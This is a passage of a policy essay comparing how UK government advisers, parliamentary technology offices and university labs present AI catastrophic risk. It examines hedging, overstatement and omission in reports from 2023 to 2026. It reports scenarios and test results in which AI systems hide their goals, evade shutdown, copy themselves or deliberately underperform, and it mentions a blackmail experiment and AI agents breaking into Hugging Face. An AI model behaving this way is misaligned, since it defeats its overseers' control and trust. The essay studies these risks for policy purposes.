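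The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, did not conclude that the government had lied. The Health Foundation's summary describes the reassurance campaign as a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2001), an MP quoted Phillips as saying that the aim of the government's presentation of the risk "was sedation". The government hadn't trusted people to understand uncertainty.

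Two of the inquiry's findings apply closely to AI. The Independent quoted its principle that "Uncertainty can justify action" and its complaint that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their risk assessments for fear of causing alarm. The inquiry also found that many people who recognised objectively that there was a risk to humans had believed in their hearts that it would never happen. A minister could easily feel the same way about an AI takeover.

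King discussed these lessons with Phillips at a meeting in April 2001, during the foot-and-mouth crisis. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001) records that open communication with the public was among them. On this view, a chief adviser has a duty to inform the public as well as to advise ministers privately. But the committees that softened their assessments also advised the government, so closeness to ministers didn't prevent understatement. The inquiry had good reason to warn against understating risks, but its rule doesn't help an adviser recognize overstatement.

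### What the office wrote in 2023

In October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, McLean's office published its first big paper on the subject, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. More than 50 experts contributed, often to "unreasonable deadlines". *Future risks of frontier AI* made the central claim that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, but added that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

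This is roughly how an adviser who had learned from BSE would write. In the BSE years a lack of proof that beef was dangerous had become an assurance that it was safe. McLean's office said publicly that the evidence couldn't settle the question, and then explained what a catastrophe would require. An AI system would have to gain control of something with great impact, such as weapons or financial systems, and be able to manipulate it while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The paper set out three ways this might happen:

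- *Misalignment*: an autonomous system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- *Single point of failure*: one company's model ends up controlling many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- *Overreliance*: people hand over critical systems to AI they don't fully understand and can't take them back.

The office was unusually frank about its sources. It warned that many of the experts who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' need for investment was highly likely to influence what their staff said in public and in private. It also published a list of its contributors, which most advisers don't do. The list includes seven people from Google DeepMind, among them Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.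 Geoffrey Hinton is also listed, as are scholars of technology and society such as Jack Stilgoe and Shannon Vallor.

The paper doesn't show which experts held which views, or how many it counted as "many". The office was more specific about when general AI might arrive, giving expert estimates that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. "Highly unlikely" is also hard to use. A 1% chance within five years would be 200 times the threshold for the National Risk Register, while a one-in-a-million chance would be too low to include.

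In the paper, the office also reported some experts' fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer harms. It wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient.

### How the office builds a scenario

The office's other two papers consist of scenarios, which are stories about how AI might develop by 2030. Officials use them to test whether a policy would hold up in very different conditions. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government published only in April 2025, explains how the team built the original set:

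1. Desk research and workshops produced 27 things that were both important to AI's future and highly uncertain. The team grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, level of use and geopolitics.
2. For each uncertainty the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
3. The team compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that made no sense. If it had decided, say, that very capable AI and very low use could not go together, eight of the 32 would have gone at once.
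4. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted to help choose the final five.
5. Writers turned each of the five into a detailed story.

The experts voted for scenarios that were diverse and interesting, which is a sensible way to choose test cases but doesn't show which future is most likely. The office also left out any new policy by the UK government, so that officials could add their own and see what changed. As a result, the first set deliberately contained no benign future. The team admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

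The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, has six uncertainties because the team separated job losses from level of use. Six would give 64 combinations if each had two outcomes, but the account of the method mentions no new round of elimination or voting. The team rewrote the stories, kept most of the old themes and added a more hopeful scenario for balance. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

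| Scenario | Capability | Security | What happens to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails, but the damage is limited |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control, and rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less |
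| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and already controls critical systems |

Open Frontier is the most informative scenario here. In it, people lose control of AI systems even though progress has slowed. Freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best, anyone can remove their safeguards, and companies have cut spending on safety research. The scenario would be useful to a minister who thinks loss of control is a concern only with superintelligence. Two of the five scenarios involve rogue systems, but that doesn't mean the chance is 40%, and the office put estimates of likelihood outside the report's scope.

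The rule about UK policy also has more exceptions than it appears to. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agree on shared safety standards.

### The same claim in 2023 and 2026

One of the seven key findings of the 2026 report is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". All four tests for distortion apply to how this sentence differs from the 2023 one.

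The claim was included both times and has become more prominent. The key findings of the January 2024 scenario set do not mention existential harm.

Taken literally, the two sentences are close in strength, since anything we can't rule out could happen. But the 2023 sentence described the state of the evidence, and the sentence after it gave the only indication of how likely the harm was. The 2026 finding gives no indication of likelihood. It also uses a single "could" for serious harms, which almost everybody accepts are possible, and for existential ones, which many experts don't. A reader will come away more worried, though the office never claimed that the probability had gone up.

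The stories have also become more definite. In the 2023 version, the testers of an advanced system suspect that it may be concealing things from them, while the narrator of Take-Off states that it is.

The Government Office for Science's 2026 report omits the view, held by many experts, that existential catastrophe is highly unlikely, so a minister reading it would not learn that anyone disagreed on the most contested claim. The Office did keep some disagreement elsewhere in the report, noting, for instance, that present methods of aligning AI might prove adequate or might face a fundamental obstacle.

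The 2023 conditions were technical, describing what an AI system would have to be and do. The key finding now uses the condition "without government intervention" instead, although the technical conditions remain in the Take-Off story. The new condition is more useful to a minister because it concerns something the minister controls. But it is there because the team left UK policy out of the scenarios. They never tested whether any intervention would work, and a reader could easily take the sentence as a finding that one would.

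The introduction to the 2026 report contains a plainer overstatement. The team stated as fact that by 2025 AI systems had become capable enough to make severe misuse much more likely, and cited Anthropic's announcement of new safeguards that May. But Anthropic had added the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger, and it hadn't demonstrated that the danger existed.

### Why the wording changed

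New evidence explains much of this. The 2026 team cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In March 2024, the longest software tasks that models could complete about half the time would take a human about four minutes. By February 2026, they would take a human 12 hours. (The half-hour figure in the *International AI Safety Report* was for tasks that agents complete reliably.) The office wrote in 2023 that a dangerous system would need to avoid being switched off, and testers have since looked for that sort of ability.

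The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, does much of that testing and has become an important source for advisers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 advanced systems. Success rates on simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also deliberately underperform in a test when told to. The institute had no evidence yet of models trying either spontaneously.

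Those limits are easy to lose in a briefing. An adviser who wrote that AI can copy itself 60% of the time would leave out that the task was simplified, that people set it up, and that the AI made no spontaneous attempts. The institute's finding on biology needs similar care. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence about written plans but weaker evidence about what those people could do in a laboratory. Outsiders can't fully check the work, since the institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret.

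All this justifies taking the routes to catastrophe more seriously than in 2023, but not leaving out the doubters, because they hadn't changed their minds. Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan were still dismissing the danger in late 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in happened a month after the report came out, so the report could not have taken it into account.

Another possible explanation is the choice of co-authors. The office wrote the 2026 report with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute. Of the six officials working under the project's three leaders, three came from the office, two from the ministry and one from the institute. The institute exists to study these dangers, so one might expect its staff to push for stronger warnings. The ministry's interest in growth would instead favour stronger claims about AI's benefits, and the report is no more cautious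 about those. Another key finding is that gains from AI "are expected to become the main source" of continued UK productivity growth, again with no mention of anyone who doubts it. Since the office dropped the caveats from good and bad news alike, compression seems a likelier cause than alarmism, though the finished report doesn't show who changed which sentence.

Another omission gives more reason to suspect the ministry's influence. The 2026 team reported that AI companies had "confidently asserted" that they know how to build general AI, but it didn't repeat the 2023 warning about the companies' commercial motives. But the team did write at length about the power of a few large firms, and only two of its 16 named outside reviewers, Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, work for companies that develop AI.

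The 2023 summit seems to have mattered least. The paper written for it was the more hedged of the two, even though a government hosting world leaders to discuss AI safety had a motive to make the danger sound large. The summit mainly sped up the work, and it may also have helped the office gather more than 50 contributors with very different views.

The doubters' absence matters because McLean wants departments to use the 2026 scenarios as a shared baseline for planning, and each department may change the claim again. In the report's case study, the Department of Health and Social Care changed the security question. The office had asked whether AI will stay controllable and act as intended, and how far malicious people will exploit it. The department asked whether governance can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". Health officials kept the Take-Off story, so they still read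 about a system with hidden goals, but they no longer asked whether anyone could control it.

### Objections to the insider

Some people worry about the power of the post because so much rests on one person's judgement. British advisers answer that the job is to gather opinions. Sir John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion", as quoted by the Institute for Government. The long lists of contributors partly support this view, but somebody still has to choose the contributors and write the one sentence that ministers will remember. Many holders of the post have also been medical scientists, who depend on others for their view of AI.

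An adviser's outlook also affects which dangers a government hears about. In 2018, Gluckman asked how new biological and digital technologies would win public acceptance and affect human wellbeing. Those are good questions, but a government that relied on them would have heard nothing about loss of control of AI.

Private advice is harder to defend because nobody outside the room can apply the four tests to it. Gluckman values informal conversations, in which an adviser can tell a minister that there is a problem with their thinking, and that candour probably does need privacy. McLean's office put existential risk in writing twice, under its own name, but the published papers don't show whether she mentioned it to the prime minister or, if she did, whether she put it at one in ten or one in a thousand.

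The most serious objection is that the adviser depends on the people who receive the advice. In 2010 Australia's chief scientist, Penny Sackett, said publicly that the country was "not acting with sufficient speed" on global warming, after the government had put its emissions trading scheme on hold. Physics World reported that she quit within nine months, and quoted James Wilsdon, who studies science policy, as saying he did not know how far the two events were connected. Other advisers may draw a lesson from the episode without knowing either. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) sets out rules for how ministers and independent advisers should treat each other, but these don't apply to employed advisers, departmental chief scientific advisers or other civil servants.

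Defenders can point out that dependence hasn't kept McLean's office quiet. It has publicly warned ministers that AI might lead to existential catastrophe and that Britain could lose much of its global influence. But those warnings are about technology, companies and foreign powers. Because the scenarios leave out UK policy, the office has never had to state whether the government's own AI plans would be enough to prevent the future described in Take-Off.

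## The case for an office that serves parliament

A minister can ask the chief scientific adviser whether an AI system could escape human control, but a backbench MP usually can't, and an opposition MP might suspect that a government employee had left something out. Many parliaments therefore fund their own offices to advise them on science and technology. Supporters point out that these offices serve every party, aren't controlled by ministers, and publish most of what they write.

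### Advice that every party can read

Ministers decide who else hears a warning that only they receive, but if a parliamentary office publishes the same warning, an opposition MP can raise it in the chamber and a committee can call witnesses. Serving all of parliament also gives the office's writers a reason not to flatter the government, because doing so would lose them the trust of people who may be in power after the next election.

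An advisory office's independence from the government matters most when the government itself makes a doubtful claim. In 1984 the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter judged a near-perfect shield so unlikely that national policy should not depend on one. The general in charge of the programme asked the OTA to withdraw the paper. The OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it. One of Reagan's own advisers could have told him the same thing in private, but Congress also needed to know because it was funding the shield.

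AI has produced milder examples. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a report for the French parliament's technology office, OPECST, said that no one was steering the national AI strategy and that it drifted with the government's announcements. It also said that the strategy's coordinator had no real authority and that the post kept falling vacant. In Britain, the House of Lords Library told peers in January 2026 that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and that a minister had promised a consultation in March 2025, but that no bill had appeared. Angela McLean's office, which leaves UK policy out of its scenarios, has published nothing comparable.

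Legislators without their own advisers still hear from lobbyists. Arthur Grimonpont, who runs advocacy at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, told a public hearing held by OPECST (*Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »*, 2026) that technology companies now have 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels. That is more than the number of members of the European Parliament.

### Four ways to build one

| Office | Who writes | Who checks the text | Does it recommend? |
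|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK, since 1989) | Staff advisers and doctoral students on placement | Outside specialists | No |
| OPECST (France, since 1983) | Deputies and senators, with staff support | The office's other members, who vote on it | Yes |
| TAB (Germany, since 1990) | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under contract | The Bundestag committee that commissions the work | It sets out options |
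| OTA (US, 1972 to 1995) | Staff and contractors | Advisory panels and outside reviewers | It set out options |

POST's board, a mix of MPs, peers and outside scientists, chooses the topics. An adviser interviews specialists, writes a few pages and sends the draft to some of them for comment. POST makes no recommendations, so members of any party can use a paper without seeming to endorse a policy.

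OPECST has 18 deputies and 18 senators, who appoint rapporteurs from among themselves. The rapporteurs interview experts, write the report and recommend what France should do. A council of scientists advises them, but the politicians make the final decisions. Unlike those who write reports at the other offices, OPECST's rapporteurs can defend their findings in the chamber and vote on them.

Researchers at TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, work much as university researchers do and usually have more time. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which had to approve each study. OTA's staff wrote options instead of recommendations. An option on loss of control might read, "If Congress wants early warning, it could require companies to report every escape from a test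 environment, which would mean more paperwork and less secrecy." A member who thinks the danger is imaginary could read that without objecting.

### Why neutrality did not save the American office

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA stayed neutral, when many other expert bodies in Washington did not, mainly as a strategy for survival rather than because of its staff's virtue. A president's advisers answer to one person, who rewards loyalty, but OTA answered to many committees, led by rivals in both parties and both chambers. If it had taken one side, it would have lost the support of the others.

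The strategy worked for two decades and then failed. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to begin with Congress's own budget. OTA cost about $20 million a year, and in Bimber's account, many members found it useful but almost none found it essential. Its neutrality had kept it from making opponents, but it had not won supporters willing to spend political capital on it. Congress defunded the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. House appropriators tried to do so in 2019 without success.

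Members of Congress now rely on several substitutes for OTA. The Congressional Research Service answers their questions and writes reports without recommendations. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, formed a science and technology team in 2019 that publishes technology assessments, including some on generative AI. Congress can also commission studies from the National Academies, which tend to be slow. None of these has a board like OTA's, where members of both parties chose the subjects together. When Senate leaders wanted to understand AI in 2023, they held nine private forums, one of them partly on "doomsday scenarios", with guests they chose. The public couldn't read the exchanges to check what senators had heard.

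### OPECST and the spectre

The French report of November 2024 is the fullest treatment of AI by any of these offices, at about 380 pages. Its three rapporteurs came from the National Rally, the Republicans and the Socialists. A fourth, from Emmanuel Macron's party, had lost her seat that July. *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), OPECST's minutes of the meeting where the rapporteurs presented the report to other members, records the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, saying that the office's work should reach the widest possible scientific consensus. That is a sensible aim for a report on vaccines, but scientists have no consensus on AI catastrophe.

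The rapporteurs open with a parody of the *Communist Manifesto*, in which the spectre of AI haunts the world and feeds "irrational anxieties" as well as excessive expectations. Readers thus learn that the fears are irrational before they learn what anyone fears. The argument comes much later, in twelve pages that sort opinion into three camps:

- *Techno-pessimists*, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, think AI threatens human existence. According to the rapporteurs, they want either a moratorium or transhumanism, the use of technology to take people beyond their natural limits.
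- *Moderate pessimists*, above all Yoshua Bengio, don't know whether general AI will arrive but think the consequences would be so large that governments should prepare.
- *Techno-optimists*, above all Yann LeCun, think today's systems lack common sense, a grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan, and would rather deal with tangible problems.

Describing three camps is better than describing two, and the rapporteurs credited Bengio with a better scientific basis than the first group. But they also judged the camps, attributing the first group's views mostly to transhumanist belief, calling existential risk "very hypothetical", and writing that the optimists' approach restores meaning to realistic politics.

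Much of the rapporteurs' case against the pessimists concerns motive. They noted that Musk backed a moratorium while his own company was behind, and that he sells brain implants that would supposedly help people keep up with AI. That is a fair reason to distrust Musk, but it doesn't apply to Bengio, who, as they also record, signed the same call for a pause in March 2023. Another witness, Siméon Campos of the French organisation SaferAI, gave them a chart projecting the computing power of future models and told them that AI would probably cause his death. They printed both, but left out the reasoning that connects them.

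They did offer one argument about likelihood, writing that general AI is possible but far from certain. They considered the singularity, in which machines move far beyond human ability, less likely, and an existential risk arising from it less likely still. This ordering is correct if each step requires the one before, because an event can't be more probable than something it depends on. But the ordering doesn't show how probable each step is. Someone who put the three steps at 80%, 60% and 30% could accept the whole argument and still be alarmed. Some routes to catastrophe also don't involve the singularity, including two of the three that McLean's office had described a year earlier, a single point of failure and overreliance.

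A specialist reviewer would probably have raised this, and might also have caught a smaller mistake. The rapporteurs placed MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, at the "University of Berkeley", but it is an independent organisation in the city of Berkeley.

### What the summary lost

Most legislators will read the summary, so the four tests matter most there. The claim about existential risk passes the test of inclusion, but the security paragraph, which covers malicious software and stolen data, leaves out biological weapons.

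The summary calls general AI an uncertain hypothesis with fragile scientific foundations. Those foundations are the scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers add computing power and data. In the main text, the rapporteurs wrote that general AI becomes fairly likely if this tendency continues. The summary keeps the doubt about whether it will continue but omits that conclusion, so it misrepresents the claim's conditions as well as its strength.

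The loss is largest on the test of spread. Sabatou and colleagues drop the middle camp and present the debate as Musk against LeCun. They give LeCun's reasons, that AI lacks common sense and real autonomy, but only Musk's remedy, merging people with machines. Any pairing of one voice from each side risks false balance, and this one matches a businessman with a winner of the Turing Award. Readers would not learn that Bengio, who shared that award with LeCun, had told the same rapporteurs that the danger deserved preparation.

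Corinne Narassiguin repeated the pairing when she presented this part of the report to the office, and added that people who fear existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions. Nobody at the meeting mentioned Bengio. When the deputy Joël Bruneau asked whether AI was still a tool if it might one day command itself, she said that it was for now, and that other risks were more urgent.

The first of the 18 recommendations, written for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, was to give up "the approach exclusively turned towards risks" that had prevailed since Bletchley Park. The word "exclusively" left room for risks, but the subjects the rapporteurs wanted to add were education and digital sovereignty, meaning France's freedom from dependence on foreign technology. Daniel Salmon, an ecologist senator, said the wording could suggest sweeping the risks under the carpet. Piednoir answered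 that the risks were real and the report balanced. Salmon voted for the report anyway, and OPECST recorded a unanimous vote, with ten of its 36 members present, including the three rapporteurs.

That minute also supports the design, because anyone can read Salmon's objection next to the vote, whereas outsiders cannot find out what a health or treasury official said about a sentence in McLean's scenarios.

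### What the hearing of April 2026 changed

Sixteen months later the office held a hearing to catch up. Piednoir admitted that some developments were arriving faster than its members had imagined. In 2024 Alexandre Sabatou had described general AI mainly through LeCun's view that progress was hitting a ceiling. At the hearing he said that most tests showed exponential progress. He recalled that LeCun had expected researchers to hit a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought general AI could come very soon. The 2024 report had described Bengio only as "agnostic". Both descriptions can be true, but "very soon" is much more likely to make a legislator act.

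The scientists' remarks supported this change of tone. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national institute for digital research, said that AI had gone in one year from a student's level in mathematics to a researcher's. He also listed loss of control among the questions that AI agents raise.

Grimonpont was the only one of nine speakers across two panels to press the issue of catastrophic risk itself. He spoke last, in a session about how businesses adopt AI. He said that models were making it easier to create pathogens, that cybersecurity might come to favour attackers, and that the most advanced systems were developing worrying abilities. He asked for a binding treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

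His evidence needed a careful review that it didn't get. He said that biosecurity experts thought AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times as likely, but he didn't give the starting figure. A fivefold rise from one in 10,000 calls for a very different policy than a fivefold rise from one in 100. He also said that models can copy themselves across the internet, adding a little later that researchers had begun to observe such things "at least" in experiments. The AI Security Institute's findings on self-copying were much more limited. The hearing covered the danger better than the report did but slightly overstated it, and a transcript includes witnesses' claims whether or not they are right.

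Narassiguin, who chaired that session and co-wrote the 2024 report, then conceded that existential risks remained very present and had been "a little" set aside in favour of shorter-term ones. She next asked about sovereignty, and in the discussion that followed no legislator asked Grimonpont about pathogens or control. Salmon, however, compared AI in a company to a fox in a henhouse and asked whether regulation was possible.

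Piednoir's closing remarks show how far the office had moved. He was convinced that nobody could stop AI. He favoured safeguards, especially for personal data and copyright, but thought that wanting to go further "would be illusory". He then recalled a video that had made a strong impression on members in 2024, in which an AI told to make paperclips goes disastrously far. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on the office's scientific council, said it showed what a stupid AI could produce, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. Chatila's description was the opposite of the thought experiment behind the video, which is about a very capable machine with a stupid goal.

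Daniel Andler, a philosopher on the same council, said that everyone present knew AI well and supported its development, so they were all inclined to persuade one another that it would work. The hearing put his objection on the record, but OPECST has left its first recommendation of 2024 in place. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months after the hearing.

### What British legislators received

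The Lords briefing of January 2026 came from a library rather than a technology office. The library's researchers summarise others' findings to prepare members for scheduled debates. They don't run studies and, unlike POST, don't usually send drafts to outside specialists.

They explained loss of control more carefully than the French summary did. They separated passive from active loss of control, and described how misalignment could arise by accident when developers specify a goal badly, and how a system might then hide what it was doing. They told peers that the harm would depend on what the system controlled and what its goals were. They wrote that some of the abilities it would need were improving, and that nobody knew how fast these would develop or whether systems would use them.

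The House of Lords Library passes on inclusion and conditions. On strength, it gives peers no figure, only "high uncertainty", though it is clear about what is uncertain. Its result on spread is mixed, because peers learned that experts disagree but not the sceptics' reasons. The case that fears of extinction are overdone appears in a footnote, as the title of an article in *The Economist*.

The proposals lean the same way, since all four organisations the researchers summarised want more action. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory testing before release, ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, and the US Centre for AI Safety wants an international off switch. RAND, whose study the government had commissioned, wants clear rules for detecting and containing an escape. The view that existing law is enough appears only in the briefing's description of government policy. A peer who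 also read the French summary would have found the sceptics' reasons there.

POST appears to have written about loss of control only in passing. The Library's briefing on the subject has 44 references, and the only POST publication among them is *Artificial intelligence: An explainer*, from December 2023. The briefing cites page 7 of it for the point that future autonomous systems might evade human oversight. The further reading adds only a glossary. If POST had published a dedicated paper, the briefing would almost certainly have listed it. POST's other work on AI has dealt with society, employment and cyber resilience. POST has the most careful procedure of the British offices, but it has told legislators little about the most contested danger, and less than the Library has with its lighter procedure.

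Parliamentary offices elsewhere in Europe show the same preference for nearer subjects. TAB's 2023 background paper on ChatGPT covered how language models work, what people might use them for and their likely effects. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which links POST, OPECST, TAB and their counterparts, chose generative AI for its 2023 joint report and AI and democracy for its 2024 report. These are proper subjects for parliaments, and they are also ones on which every member office has something to say and no party objects to the question.

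### Politicians, industry or date

The French and British texts differ in who wrote them, what their countries want from AI, and when they appeared, so one can't simply blame the politicians.

The date explains part of the difference. In November 2024 the press was reporting that OpenAI's next model had improved less than expected, and the rapporteurs cited that reporting at length. By January 2026 the Library could cite the AI Security Institute's tests and the blackmail experiment. But material on loss of control was already available in 2024. The rapporteurs had interviewed Bengio and read his first international report, and POST had mentioned the risk a year before them.

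Industrial policy explains the first recommendation better. Sabatou and colleagues feared that France would become a "digital colony", and wrote that a good AI at home was better than a very good one abroad. They attacked the government's strategy as weak but shared its goal, so their independence from ministers helped less here than one might expect. Belonging to all parties protects an office well against the bias of any one party, but poorly against an assumption they all share. They did disagree about how to achieve sovereignty, since Sabatou wanted as much as possible built in France and Narassiguin preferred to work at the European scale. The recommendation calls for a "French or European" industry, which obscures this disagreement.

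The summary's failings most likely come from who wrote it. The main text has the same date, country and industrial hopes, but it includes Bengio's position, while the summary leaves it out and uses Musk to represent the worried side. Politicians know that a famous name is easier to remember than a middle position, and the office's procedure was to send the summary to other politicians for approval, not to specialists who might have objected. Politicians don't always dismiss the danger, though. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee accepted that existential risk had a "non-zero likelihood".

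A fourth cause is the question asked, and much of the British advantage comes from one peer's choice of subject. The presidents and senior members of both French chambers asked OPECST about new developments in AI as a whole, and its report gave about 3% of its pages to existential risk and general AI. Lord Fairfax asked about AI that escapes control, and the Library gave him a briefing on that.

### Small staffs, safe topics and silence

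Critics say that these offices are too small for a subject that changes this fast. POST and TAB each have few enough staff to fit in a classroom, and neither could run the AI Security Institute's tests. Supporters reply that they don't need to, because their job is to select and explain evidence that others produce, as the Library's researchers did with material from the institute, the international report and McLean's office. But in Britain the government does most of the testing, so even an office that is independent of ministers can get most of its evidence from a ministry.

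Caution about topics is a harder problem to solve. A board drawn from all parties will tend to choose subjects that no party finds embarrassing, and until recently AI takeover was embarrassing. The Library shows a way round this, because once Fairfax had a slot in the debating schedule, the researchers had to cover his subject without any board's agreement. An office that reserved a few papers a year for questions from individual members would hear about unfashionable dangers sooner, though it would also have to write about some silly ones.

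The last complaint is that an office that avoids recommendations may start to avoid any claim that seems to imply one, such as "AI could escape control," which strongly implies that somebody should act. OTA's defenders would point to Carter's paper, which took no position on policy but was blunt about the physics. OPECST's defenders could add that its members are free to speak bluntly about policy too, and that an office whose reports are written by members of parliament has allies there when budgets are cut. By 2023 OPECST had existed for 40 years, about twice as long as OTA did. Its 18th recommendation on AI was that parliament put OPECST in charge of monitoring the government's AI policy.

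Neither design stops an office from leaving out a claim without telling anyone. Preventing that would take a separate rule, but it would require little work. Each paper on AI could list the serious dangers its authors considered and left out, with a brief reason for each. A member who disagreed with a reason would then know what to ask for.

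## The case for university policy labs

Angela McLean's office published its first long paper on advanced AI in 2023, and OPECST's report followed in 2024. By then a few university centres had been studying its dangers for years, although no government had asked them to. Supporters of these policy labs argue that outsiders with secure jobs and specialist knowledge can start work before a subject becomes respectable. They also argue that because several labs compete, policymakers don't have to depend on one adviser's judgement.

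### Starting early and disagreeing

In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ben Garfinkel, who directs this British research centre on AI governance, recalls that its founders began ten years earlier from the premise, "speculative at the time", that AI would probably transform the world within decades. The most impressive systems then played Go and Atari games. A parliamentary office with a cross-party board would have struggled to justify a paper on that premise, and few ministers would have asked for one. Georgetown University opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still "speculative and poorly understood" and that the grant might be premature.

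Labs that start early can also supply the terms that lawmakers use. In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and a large group at Stanford coined the term "foundation models" for large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Four years later California's legislators used the term in a law.

A lab can also let a specialist spend months on one question. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score doesn't show a minister how much likelier an attack has become. Luca Righetti of GovAI built a model to estimate this, using past attacks, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from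 0.15% to 1.0%. He equated this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. Six subject experts and five expert forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty.

Righetti's estimate came with a starting figure and conditions, unlike Arthur Grimonpont's claim to French legislators about man-made pandemics. A careless briefing could still present his conditional estimate as a finding that the risk has already risen almost sevenfold.

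Competition helps whichever side is out of favour. When GovAI began, AI safety was a fringe subject, and GovAI's researchers could work on it without first persuading a ministry. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, sceptics may need the same freedom, and some of the most prominent sceptics work at universities.

### How labs reach policymakers

CSET's founders planned to write short papers and give briefings that offered officials practical options. Briefings are quick and can be frank, but they often leave no public text, so outsiders can't check whether a caveat was lost. Courses reach staff before they need an answer. Sixteen people completed GovAI's twelve-week remote policy course in 2025, and GovAI planned an open round for autumn 2026 aimed at staff in Congress and the US executive branch. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also teaches policymakers.

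Testimony is public, and legislators can challenge a witness on the spot, though they often don't, as Grimonpont's hearing showed. The committee also decides whom to invite.

In a secondment, a lab lends a researcher to a public body. GovAI has lent people to the British department that houses McLean's office and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Secondees learn what officials need to know, which was Gluckman's main argument for advisers inside government. But during the secondment they probably can't publish as freely as their colleagues at the lab.

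Fellowships train people who may later become policymakers. In 2025, GovAI selected 81 fellows from 18,000 applications for three-month placements. Recent fellows have gone to the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. A fellow who becomes an official brings a way of thinking about risk, which may matter more than any single paper and is much harder to trace. Critics object when foundations pay for fellows who work in legislators' offices.

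A commissioned report is the most formal channel, and legislators used California's, published in 2025, most directly. The European Union has gone further by asking academics and other specialists to help draft rules. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for the most powerful AI models.

### Four labs compared

| Lab | Host and size | Main subjects | What its people have told policymakers about catastrophic risk |
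|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Georgetown University; began with $55 million for five years | AI and national security, foreign technology | Governments need compulsory reports of AI incidents |
| Stanford HAI | Stanford University; draws on professors from many departments | AI in general, from health care to law | No common position |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Princeton University; shared by engineering and public affairs | Digital technology and society | Its best-known AI scholars expect institutions to slow AI's effects, and favour resilience |
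| GovAI | Independent, formerly at Oxford; 40 full-time staff and $11.9 million spent in 2025 | Rules for advanced AI, company safety policies, biological threats, economics | The danger is serious enough to need estimates and limits on what companies release |

GovAI was part of Oxford in 2019, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. That April it moved its office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, where it is easier to meet officials, but where it has fewer colleagues nearby who think its whole subject is a mistake.

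The labs are also less separate than they appear in the table. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and been a research affiliate of GovAI. If CSET and GovAI agree about a risk, a minister shouldn't count that as two independent opinions.

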